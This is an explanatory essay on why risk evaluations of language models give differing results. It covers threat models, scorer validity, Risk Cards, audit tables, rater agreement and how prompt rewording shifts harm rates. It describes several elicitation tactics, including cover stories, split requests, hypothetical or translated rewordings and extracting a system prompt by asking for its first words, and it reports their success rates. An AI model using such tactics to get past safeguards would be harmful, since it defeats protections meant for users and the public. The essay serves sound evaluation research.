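# Why risk evaluations of language models give different results: prompts, methods and context

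## What a risk evaluation measures and what can change its result

A risk evaluation tests a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for harmful or unwanted behaviour. Evaluators send the model requests or set it tasks, then examine its responses, which might include instructions for a fraud, somebody's home address or abuse aimed at a religious group. They use the responses to draw up a risk profile, the pattern of risks they attribute to the model by kind of harm, severity and frequency. Developers publish these findings in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and governments have begun to require evaluations. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the European Union's AI Act as an example, and warns that requiring evaluations without defining what counts as valid evidence leaves developers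 free to choose the prompts, scoring and thresholds.

Two evaluations of the same model can give quite different risk profiles. One team may have made a mistake, but the profiles can also differ because the teams sent different requests, tried more or less hard to get harmful responses, or used different criteria for what counts as harmful.

### The parts of an evaluation

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for guidance on creating a phishing website, a page that imitates a bank or a shop to collect passwords. Evaluators have to decide several things before they can turn that request into an entry in a risk profile.

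The result depends first on the target model. Besides the trained network, this includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is), the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers, and the company that hosts it. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends recording all of these. The same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts, and its answers vary somewhat even at temperature zero. Evaluators should also state whether they left the developer's safeguards on. The guidance covers automated capability tests, not adversarial testing, but the response to a phishing request depends on the same settings.

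The result also depends on the test prompts. The phishing request is one entry in a list, and any average is taken over that list. If the list contains only harmful requests, it can't show whether a model refuses them because it recognises the harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) illustrates this with encoded requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99 percent of the harmful ones, which could mean that it recognised the harm through the encoding or that it refused anything encoded. Distinguishing between these explanations requires harmless requests in the same encoding.

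The evaluators also need a way to draw out the behaviour, which they call elicitation. They might send the phishing request once, unchanged, or they might reword it twenty times, pose as a company's security trainer, split the request across several innocent-looking messages, or have another program search for a wording that works.

Suppose the model replies with a few paragraphs on how phishing pages usually deceive visitors, gives no code, and adds a warning about the law. A judge then has to decide whether the answer is harmful. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories), or a second language model with written grading instructions.

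Evaluators then use a counting rule to turn the verdicts into a figure. If they made ten attempts at one goal and the judge marked one answer as harmful, they can report a harmful-response rate of 10 percent. They can also count the goal as reached, which adds one full success to the attack success rate. That rate is the share of goals reached under a stated rule for counting attempts.

The last factor is the context of use. A realistic imitation of a bank's login page is useful both to a thief and to an employer who wants to train staff. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, argued that harm depends on who uses a system and for what purpose. They proposed testing at three layers: what the system can produce, what happens when people use it, and how widespread use affects institutions. Of the evaluations they surveyed, 85.6 percent dealt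 with what the system can produce, 9.1 percent with people's use of it and 5.3 percent with wider effects. The survey is three years old, so these proportions may have changed.

### What happened and how often

An evaluation can produce qualitative or quantitative findings. A qualitative finding describes what happened and gives an example, such as a tester who posed as a security trainer, asked for a sample login page, and received working code that copied a real bank's page. A quantitative finding gives a frequency, such as usable help in 5 of 100 phishing requests. Audit tables, which people fill in by hand, mostly contain qualitative findings, while benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a fixed scoring rule, produce rates and scores.

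Neither kind can replace the other. The login page proves that the model can produce one under at least one set of conditions, but not how often it does. The figure of 5 in 100 doesn't show how severe the results were, since they could be five working pages or five vague paragraphs. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses, was traditionally used to collect qualitative information and is increasingly used to produce rates. They do not think all red teaming should produce measurements. Some of its value lies in finding problems that nobody had thought to look for, which a list of prompts written in advance can't include.

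### Why a harm rate does not belong to the model alone

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a result such as "5 percent harmful" depends jointly on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (roughly, who is trying to do what, and with what means) and how the evaluators sampled prompts and answers. A change in any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

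Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected one answer per prompt from each of 13 openly available models, then ran the same answers through five scorers, each taken from a different published benchmark. For the prompts of a benchmark named ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own scorer marked about 97 percent of the answers as unsafe, while the scorer from JailbreakBench marked about 12 percent. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any attempt at an answer as unsafe, but JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details. This is an extreme pair, and the researchers dropped the ForbiddenQuestions scorer from several later comparisons because it flagged nearly everything. The other four scorers still differed, marking from 12 to 45 percent of the answers as unsafe.

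The form of the question can have a similar effect. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models matched items with and without answer options. On items testing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the models avoided it in 33.7 percent of multiple-choice answers and 53.3 percent of open-ended ones. On a test of social bias, the share of safe answers was 94.3 percent in the multiple-choice form and 99.2 percent in the open-ended form. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect both question form and scoring method. Published scores will usually differ in both respects too, so knowing this hardly helps a reader compare two of them.

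### Estimand, estimate and threat model

If the result depends on so much besides the model, evaluators have to say which quantity they meant to measure. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand, and the number a study produces the estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary drug trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40 percent on the standard one. Those percentages are estimates from the people in the trial. The claim that the new treatment is better is about a larger population of patients, whose survival rates are the estimands. Nobody would accept that claim if the trial had counted two-year survival for one group and three-year survival for the other, however many patients took part.

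A benchmark score can estimate more than one quantity. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to pick. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the fixed questions even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar ones. NIST was writing about tests of ability, but the distinction also applies to risk evaluations. For example, the rate at which a model helps with 100 particular phishing requests is also the best estimate of how often it helps with phishing requests of that sort, but the estimate for the wider group has a larger margin of error.

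For attacks on a model, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through a threat model, an idea they take from computer security. It has three parts:

- The success criterion, *s*, defines which answers count as undesirable. For phishing it might be "gives working code or steps that a novice could follow".
- The goal distribution, *D*, describes what attackers want and in what proportions. Phishing might make up half of the goals, or one in a thousand.
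- The conditions, *C*, cover the attackers' resources, information and constraints: how many attempts they get, whether they can change the system prompt, whether they can practise on another model first.

With one attempt per goal, the estimand is the probability that the criterion is met when a goal *P* comes from *D* and the model *L* answers it under the conditions *C*:

α = Pr( s(L(P), P) = 1 )

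Evaluators cannot compute this directly. The criterion *s* is an ideal, something like the verdict of an expert who applies the written policy without error, and *D* is a population that nobody can list in full. So they substitute a real judge, *J*, for the criterion and a finite list of *n* prompts for the population, and calculate

estimate = (1/n) × the number of answers that J marks as harmful.

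Other ways of counting attempts define other estimands, even with the same prompts and the same judge.

### Reliability and validity

The estimate can differ from the estimand because of random variation or systematic error. Random variation comes from the draw of prompts and from chance in the model's answers. If the true rate is 5 percent, a run of 100 independent prompts will usually produce between one and nine harmful answers, and a larger run will usually give a rate closer to 5 percent. Systematic error shifts the result in the same direction each time. If a judge mistakes warnings for instructions, increasing the sample from 100 answers to 100,000 makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

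Reliability is how closely results agree when someone repeats a measurement, and validity is how well the measurement captures what it claims to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a harm score that works by searching answers for listed keywords. The same text always gets the same score, so the scoring rule is perfectly repeatable. But one refusal, which says that the model cannot "address" the request because the information would be "harmful and illegal", gets a harm score of 30 because the program finds "address", "harm" and "illegal". A dangerous answer that uses none of the listed words scores 0. The score can even fall after a successful attack, because the model stops producing refusals that contain the keywords.

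Such rules can change a study's conclusions. Gringras compared a keyword-based refusal detector with a language-model judge on five exploratory findings, and the two methods gave different results on four of them. One rate of information leakage was 39.3 percent with the keyword detector and 4.4 percent with the judge. The judge can also make errors, but a ninefold gap is far too large for sampling error to explain.

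The keyword score fails as an instrument because it was meant to detect harm but detects something else. An evaluation can also go wrong earlier, in the definition. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that defines undesirable behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". A program could check this without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate these problems by distinguishing four levels, adapted from political science: the background concept (everything people might mean by "harmful"), an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. In their view, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the vague concept to the instrument, so nobody can tell exactly what the numbers measure.

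No answer key exists for "harmful", so evidence of validity has to be indirect. One check is whether different tests of the same thing agree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether different benchmarks rank models more similarly on the same kind of harm than a single benchmark ranks them across different kinds. Fraud passed narrowly, with an average rank correlation (where 1 means identical rankings) of 0.842 between benchmarks and 0.813 within them. Privacy failed, with 0.290 between benchmarks and 0.685 within them. Only four of ten categories passed, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory, partly because they matched categories by their labels. Still, the privacy result suggests that privacy scores from different benchmarks may measure largely different things.

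Validity also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Wallach and colleagues say evaluators must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the term "external validity" for whether results from test conditions hold in real use.

### One invented model, three profiles

Suppose we know exactly how a model behaves. When asked directly for help with fraud, it gives usable help 5 percent of the time, and another 5 percent of the time it discusses the subject in general terms without providing anything usable. For requests to expose someone's private data, these figures are 2 and 40 percent, and for requests to write abuse about a group, they are 1 and 20 percent. Otherwise it refuses.

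A bank wants to use the model to answer customers. In a sample of real messages, it finds that 20 of every 10,000 ask for help with fraud, 50 for someone else's data and 10 for abuse. It counts only answers that give usable help. A security team is concerned with determined attackers, so it tries each goal ten times and counts the goal as reached if any attempt yields usable help. If each fraud attempt has a 5 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A consumer group sends each harmful request once and objects to any answer that engages with it at all.

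| Kind of harm | Bank: expected harmful answers per 10,000 messages | Security team: goals reached within ten attempts | Consumer group: answers that engage with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | 40% | 10% |
| Private data | 1 | 18% | 42% |
| Abuse of a group | 0.1 | 10% | 21% |

The bank sees a rare problem, split evenly between fraud and private data. The security team sees a serious weakness, with fraud at the top. The consumer group sees private data as the main concern, though nearly all of its 42 percent is general discussion that the other two would not have counted. Each set-up is defensible for its purpose, and each figure is correct for the quantity it estimates. To convert one column into another, evaluators need the underlying rates, the mix of customers' messages and the assumption about repeated attempts. These are given in this example, but evaluators of a real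 model would have to measure them.

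## Risk tables built by hand

An audit table lists risks in its rows. Its cells record what auditors found when they tested a model for each risk, usually with an example. To make the table, the auditors choose the risks, write probes (prompts meant to reveal a risk), read and grade the answers, and attach the exchanges that best support each grade.

### Risk Cards

Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) set out a full version of this method in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. They distinguish a hazard, something that could cause harm, from the harm itself and from the risk, which combines the likelihood of the harm with its impact. A model that makes up facts presents the same hazard everywhere, but the risk may be high if people ask it about politics and low if they use it to write fiction. Each card therefore describes a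 risk rather than a model, and auditors pick only the cards that matter for a given use, such as a translation app.

A card has eight fields. The table below explains each one and shows a shortened card for prompt extraction, in which a user gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions.

| Field | What it holds | Card on prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A short name | Prompt extraction |
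| Description | What the risk is and where it arises | The model reveals proprietary information about its prompt or configuration |
| Categorisation | The risk's place in published lists of harms | A privacy harm in one list, an information harm in another |
| Harm types | Who could suffer which kind of harm | Developer: social and financial; provider: legal |
| Harm references | Evidence that the harm is real, or laws against it | A blog post and a tweet about the attack |
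| Actions required for harm | What else has to happen before anyone suffers | An outsider must extract the information, recognise it and act on it |
| Sample prompt and output | A real exchange | A request for the first 50 words of the prompt, and the model's instructions in reply |
| Notes | Anything else | Empty |

The field for required actions keeps auditors from treating every bad answer as a harm. If the model invents a plausible set of instructions, nobody has extracted real information from it. Similarly, on the hate speech card, the text can hurt readers and the group it attacks, but publishers are at risk only if they publish it without disavowing it.

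The cards describe risks in general, and the researchers advise against naming the model behind a sample exchange because models change so quickly. Findings about a particular model come from the audit. The auditors write down the application, the model version and the settings. They choose cards and testers, and plan how to probe for each risk and for how long. Then they try to provoke the behaviour by hand, using the sample prompt as a starting point that they might reword, send several times or put inside a poem. Derczynski and colleagues ask them to record the number of tests and the prompts that failed as well as those that worked. Without those records, a reader can't tell how many attempts an example took.

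The researchers also want reports to describe the assessors. People from a stereotyped group, for instance, are best placed to judge what harm each stereotype does, and a company that audits its own model has a conflict of interest.

They argue for doing all this by hand because automatic scoring misses some harmful text, works worst in languages with little training data, and becomes outdated. For example, some classifiers marked any message with the word "toot" as profane, which became a problem when the social network Mastodon used that word for its posts. They also argue that auditors who see only scores stop learning how a model fails. Becoming outdated is less of a problem for language-model judges, which can take context into account, but they make errors of their own. Manual work, however, is expensive, and reading harmful answers for days can distress the people who do it.

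### What became of the cards

The researchers published a starter set and hoped that others would extend it, but there is little sign that many did. The project's public repository had 30 stars (users' bookmarks) in March 2025 and no changes since May 2024, according to its ecosyste.ms index page, *Language Model Risk Cards*.

The cards remain in use mainly through garak, a free program for testing language models. Its probes send prompts to the model, and its detectors score the answers (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024). garak's documentation lists eight probes based on Risk Cards. They cover anthropomorphisation (encouraging people to see the model as human), bullying, deadnaming (using a trans person's former name), profanity, quack medicine, sexual content, sexualisation and slurs. The eight probes contain 27 prompts in total. Three have only one prompt each, including the quack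 medicine probe, whose prompt is a question about the benefits of vaginal steaming.

By default, garak runs six of the probes and leaves out the two for anthropomorphisation and profanity. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* includes the same six in a sample set-up for the company's own auditing tool. The cards therefore still influence testing somewhat, but in a form rather far from the original idea. Some of the scoring is crude. garak's detector for anthropomorphisation looks for first-person pronouns. One prompt asks how the model likes its steaks done, and the sensible reply "I am a program and do not eat" would count as a failure because it contains "I".

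garak does save the prompts and answers, so an auditor can read them and fill in a table by hand. A user who looks only at the summary gets a very small benchmark.

### Two kinds of published table

In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg (2024) proposed a standard report for people who buy or regulate AI systems. They worked at Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance tools, and wrote profiles of five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot. The central table has nine rows: abuse and misuse, compliance, environmental and societal impact, explainability and transparency, fairness and bias, long-term and existential risk, performance and robustness, privacy, and security. In each row, one mark shows whether the risk applies to the product and another shows whether the developer has done anything to reduce it.

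Sherman and Eisenberg inferred which harmful scenarios were plausible from public documents, such as technical papers, marketing material and other people's evaluations, rather than by probing the models as users of Risk Cards do. They could therefore mark a risk because it was plausible, even if nobody had seen the product cause it. For risks that come from the model, they judged mitigation by comparing the product with one trained for performance alone, so almost any safeguard was enough to mark the risk as mitigated.

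The researchers acknowledge that counting ticks gives a remote danger, such as a model learning to acquire resources for itself, the same weight as racial stereotypes in hiring decisions. They considered numerical scores, but thought that without data on actual harm the scores would mostly reflect the profiler's priorities. They also suggest that the profiler's relationship to the developer may affect the result more than anything else. An outsider can include facts that would embarrass the developer, but won't know about tests the developer hasn't disclosed.

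Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains a table based on testing. Its five rows cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, and misalignment. The columns give the main results, the relevant "critical capability level" (CCL), and whether the model reached it. A CCL is the level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The CBRN row describes the model's information as accurate and "occasionally actionable", but generally not new, complete or detailed enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. The last column in that row reads "CCL not reached".

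### Four claims in one cell

Auditors can use a cell to claim that a behaviour can occur, that it occurs often, that it is severe, or that they did not find it. These claims need different evidence. One saved exchange is enough to establish that the behaviour can occur. A claim about frequency needs a count of failures and attempts, and the kind of prompts used. A claim about severity needs an explanation of what the answer would let someone do that they couldn't do otherwise. "Not found" means little without a list of what the auditors tried. OpenAI warned in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

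Google's CBRN cell mixes several of these claims. It reports that the model did give actionable information. "Occasionally" and "generally" indicate frequency, but the cell has no counts. The part about helping attackers concerns severity, and the final verdict concerns a threshold. A hurried reader could easily take "not reached" to mean "not found". Google later reports that outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four steps from minimal to catastrophic. This is consistent with the verdict, because a model can help an attacker somewhat and still fall short of the threshold, but the two labels give very different impressions. The cybersecurity cell is easier to interpret because it includes counts: the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one from start to finish.

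Labels such as "partial" cause the most trouble. An auditor might use "partial" to describe frequency (the model gave full help in some attempts), severity (it gave incomplete help in every attempt) or conditions (it failed in one language only). The auditor might also mean that the team had time for only half the probes, which describes the audit rather than the model.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid some of this. Government AI institutes jointly tested two openly available models in ten languages, and human annotators graded the answers and commented on borderline cases. The paper reports that in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili the models sometimes gave a warning followed by "partial or suggestive harmful instructions". This description separates how often the instructions appeared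 ("sometimes") from how complete they were ("partial"). During the exercise, the annotators also added a "not applicable" label for answers that didn't fit the original choices.

### One row, two auditors

The same report includes the kind of answer that auditors disagree about. Someone asked for a discreet way to find a person's physical address from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The model warned that this could be illegal, then gave an outline for "educational purposes". It mentioned online lookup tools but added that they usually can't find an exact address.

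Suppose two auditors test the same model with the same settings to fill in a row called "helps to find a private person's home".

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 6 direct requests | 24 requests, most with a cover story about a lost relative or an unpaid debt |
| Answers | 5 refusals; 1 warning followed by general advice | 14 refusals; 7 warnings followed by general advice; 3 search plans that a stranger could follow |
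| What counts as a failure | A plan that a stranger could follow | Any advice that helps the search |
| Entry in the cell | "Not found" | "Frequent: 10 of 24" |

The two auditors can find the source of the difference by exchanging answers and keeping their own grading rules. Auditor A would find 3 failures among B's 24 answers, so the probes account for the change from "not found" to "found". Auditor B would find 1 failure among A's 6 answers. Grading B's answers by B's rule instead of A's raises the count from 3 to 10.

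Auditor A's result is also weak evidence that the model is safe. If direct requests produced a usable plan one time in eight, as B's cover stories did, six independent attempts would still all fail about 45 percent of the time.

Now suppose the table allows only "yes", "partial" and "no". Both auditors could reasonably write "partial" for different findings. A would write it because one answer gave part of the help requested, and B because the model refused more often than it helped.

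### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two auditors grade many cells, they can calculate how often their grades match. The raw percentage is misleading because some matches would happen by chance. Two people who mark nearly everything "safe" will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. *CUAAudit* (2026), a study of models that check the work of other AI systems, gives the usual formula:

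κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching grades, and p_e is the share expected if the auditors graded independently, with each using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Take a table of 100 cells in which each auditor marks 30 as risky and they agree on 80. By chance, both would mark a cell risky with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both would mark it safe with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Expected agreement is therefore 0.58, and

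κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

This agreement is "moderate" on the conventional scale by Landis and Koch. The counts may be more informative. The two auditors agreed that 20 cells were risky and 60 were safe, and each marked another 10 as risky that the other marked as safe. They therefore agreed on only half of the 40 cells that at least one of them marked as risky.

Kappa also has a margin of error. In this example, the 95 percent interval is about 0.34 to 0.71. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents, and reports a kappa of 0.20 with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because the interval includes zero, the agreement could be due to chance alone. The analysis uses a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less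 than large ones and so also suits tables with ordered grades such as "minor", "serious" and "critical".

Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if one label is rare. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.341 for two annotators who agreed on 83.3 percent of 18 items at one step. It argues that this understates their agreement and adds an adjusted figure of 0.666, which ignores how common each label is. In a risk table, the adjusted figure can hide disagreement about which cells are risky. Suppose two auditors again agree on 80 of 100 cells, but each marks only 10 as risky. Then they marked none of the same cells as risky. Kappa is −0.11, while the adjusted figure is 0.6.

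Auditors seem to agree less on how severe a problem is than on what kind of problem it is, though the evidence is thin. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 for the category of a software defect and 0.46 for its severity. The sample had only 18 defects, the second coder was a language model, and the interval for the severity kappa runs from almost 0 to 0.81.

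Clear definitions probably help graders agree. For *Code Red!* (2025), three researchers discussed the labels, wrote longer definitions and chose examples before independently grading 1,000 answers on a four-level scale of harmfulness. Their pairwise kappas were between 0.91 and 0.95. This very good agreement shows that they applied the same rule consistently, but not that another group would accept it.

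Agreement between raters can also vary with the model they are grading. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) uses Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that works for more than two raters. Alpha was 0.818 for answers from GPT-4o and 0.534 for answers from Claude Sonnet 3.5. Some of the gap may come from the mix of grades, since alpha tends to fall when nearly all answers get the same grade. Even so, a table comparing the two models would contain grades of unequal reliability.

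These statistics isolate differences in grading only if the auditors grade the same answers. If they probe the model separately, as A and B did, a low kappa could come from differences in the probes, the grading or both.

### Choosing the rows

A risk with no row in the table can't appear in the profile, however often the model causes it. Google's table has no row for fraud or hate speech because the framework behind it covers only a few areas in which the company expects severe harm. Other lists reflect their makers' experience. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which grew out of audits of more than fifty systems, calls its structure "a residue of practice, not a neutral partition of the risk space". Its most developed categories are those that kept coming up in the auditors' work.

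The people who grade the answers may have little say over which harms the table lists. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in the joint test of ten languages. The institutes discussed the harm categories together, but Singapore chose the models, built the scoring tools and led the analysis. The Kenyan team found differences of up to 31 percentage points between the two models in Kiswahili, using a list of harms that others had defined.

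Auditors also have to decide how finely to divide the risks. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes the Eticas list as having 10 main risks, 21 sub-groups and 70 sub-categories, while a collection from MIT contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Derczynski and colleagues accept cards for both "hate speech" and "misogyny" if different uses call for different levels of detail.

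How auditors divide risks into rows can change a model's profile a good deal. Suppose a table has ten rows and the model's only fault is that it writes abuse about women. If "hate speech" is one row, 1 row in 10 is risky. If the auditors split that row into five by target group, 1 in 14 is risky. If they split it into five kinds of abuse about women, 5 in 14 are risky. Broad rows can also hide differences. For example, one cell covers all four CBRN areas. In Google's tests, the nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that was new, while the benefit in the other three areas was largely saved time. Automatic tools have the same problem. Derczynski and colleagues note that garak can group one set of results under several lists of risks, and that each grouping produces different headline results.

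### What a table records that a score cannot

A table can preserve the reasons for a grade. In the joint test, Vij and colleagues report that on average 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, against 73.7 percent of the other's. The annotators' comments contain details that nobody could recover from those averages. One Telugu answer to a question about a person's parentage was incomprehensible and full of invented details, so it was hardly a safe answer or a useful disclosure. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite, and an annotator has to know the language well to recognise these replies as refusals.

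Comments can also show that an auditor's judgments are inconsistent. Annotators in the exercise sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers to check their work.

Some comments concerned faults in the test itself. The Canadian institute graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators pointed out that the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016, so helping with the request would not have violated copyright there.

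## How the choice and wording of test prompts change the result

The request about *The Waste Land* was a poor test item in any wording, but wording can also change the result for a sound item. Evaluators can reword a request, for example by asking "How do I find out where someone lives?" instead of "How can I get a person's home address?" They can also change its form by making it a multiple-choice question, presenting it as hypothetical or adding that the matter is urgent. Or they can use different requests.

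If a test measures what a model is willing to help with, rewording the prompts shouldn't change the result much. Changing the form of a prompt may give the model a different task. Changing the list of prompts changes what the test estimates, because the resulting rate applies to a different population of requests.

### When a rewording keeps the meaning

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of why models refuse harmless requests, gives a usable rule for rewriting prompts. The closest rewrite must keep exactly the same entities, events and actions. A looser one may drop one of them, and the loosest may drop any number. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) also limits what a writer may add. Its template for rephrasing harmless requests forbids urgency, secrecy and suspicious framing, since any of these might cause a refusal. Under these rules, a rewording could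 not add "tonight" to "I need to know where she lives" because that would add urgency.

It can be hard to tell whether hypothetical framing changes only a prompt's wording or also its meaning. A full answer to "How do I open this lock without a key?" would also answer "Hypothetically, how could someone open this lock without a key?" But the second version suggests that the person asking might be, for example, writing a novel, and a model could reasonably take that into account. Prompt writers may also soften a request when they make it hypothetical, so that it asks whether something is possible rather than how to do it.

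In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 370 harmful requests in four ways and used a language model to check whether each version kept the harmful intent. The model classified the intent as intact in 91.9 percent of paraphrases, 93.8 percent of Chinese translations and 94.1 percent of versions that mixed the two languages, but in only 82.4 percent of indirect or hypothetical versions. The same model also graded the answers, so these figures are approximate, but about one in six of the indirect versions may have been milder requests.

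Another check is to grade the answer against the original request. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared a blunt, a direct and an indirect version of each. Language models and human annotators checked that the versions asked for the same thing. In eight attempts at each request, Gemma-4-31B-IT, an openly available Google model, complied at least once with 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

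The model refused 344 bluntly worded requests but answered a softer version of each. For 297 of these (86 percent), two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful by the standard of the original request. In the other 47 cases, the softer wording may have made the request itself milder, or the model may have given weak answers.

Hypothetical framing usually changes the apparent purpose of a request but not the information it asks for. Evaluators would do best to treat it as a change of form, report its results separately, and grade the answers against the original request.

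### How far rewording moves a score

Researchers first raised concerns about prompt wording in tests of ability. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) and *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to a prompt, even in punctuation, could shift a model's score.

Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six ability benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. They compared rigid scoring rules, such as extracting an answer in an expected format, with a language-model judge that scored answers by their meaning. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates under the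 rigid rule. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under that rule and half a point with the judge. The ranking of four openly available models also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results.

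Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence is persuasive for average scores on their benchmarks, but less so for individual questions. When people graded a sample of answers, 73 percent of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. The verdict on each of the others changed at least once, and these changes partly cancelled out in the average. The benchmark questions also had correct answers to compare with, which requests for harmful help don't have.

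Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a safety test. They sent each request and its four rewrites to five models at temperature zero. One judge marked whether each answer gave operationally useful harmful content. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced such an answer.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed English and Chinese | Indirect or hypothetical | At least one version |
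|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

Paraphrasing changed most of the averages by less than two points, and no rewrite was the most dangerous for every model. The ranking of the models was less stable than the averages. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate with the original wording and the second lowest with indirect wording, though its rate may have dropped partly because some requests lost their harmful intent when reworded. GPT-4o mini had about half the rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original English, but a clearly higher rate than Gemini in Chinese.

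The last column is higher because different requests succeeded in different versions. Unlike the other columns, it estimates the share of requests for which at least one of five versions works, and that share can't fall as evaluators add versions. To test whether repetition alone would have the same effect, Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests five times to two of the models. No request that had received a safe response received an unsafe one when repeated, so chance variation can't explain the extra failures in those two models. But three of the four rewrites relied on the same Chinese translation software, and a different set of rewrites might have produced a larger or smaller increase.

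Rewording can also make a model refuse harmless requests it would otherwise answer. Among 250 harmless requests, 6 to 18 percent, depending on the model, got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in at least one rewrite. Evaluators who test only harmful requests will miss these refusals.

Karne's jump from 12 to 340 answered requests is much larger than these modest averages, partly because it compares two extremes. Gemma answered 60 of the 647 requests in the benchmarks' own wording, so the indirect versions raised the number almost sixfold rather than 28-fold. Karne also tested a different model and gave it eight attempts at each request, where Zhou and colleagues allowed one. A benchmark with one wording per request can therefore give a fair average for one model and a misleading one for another, and evaluators can't tell which without trying other wordings.

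### The ARENA study of alignment tests

Most studies of how prompt wording affects results look at a model's abilities or its responses to harmful requests. In July 2026, participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, spent five days studying alignment tests, which examine a model's own conduct, such as whether it lies or flatters. They used MASK, which tests honesty; APE, which tests whether a model tries to persuade people of harmful things; and a sycophancy test they wrote themselves.

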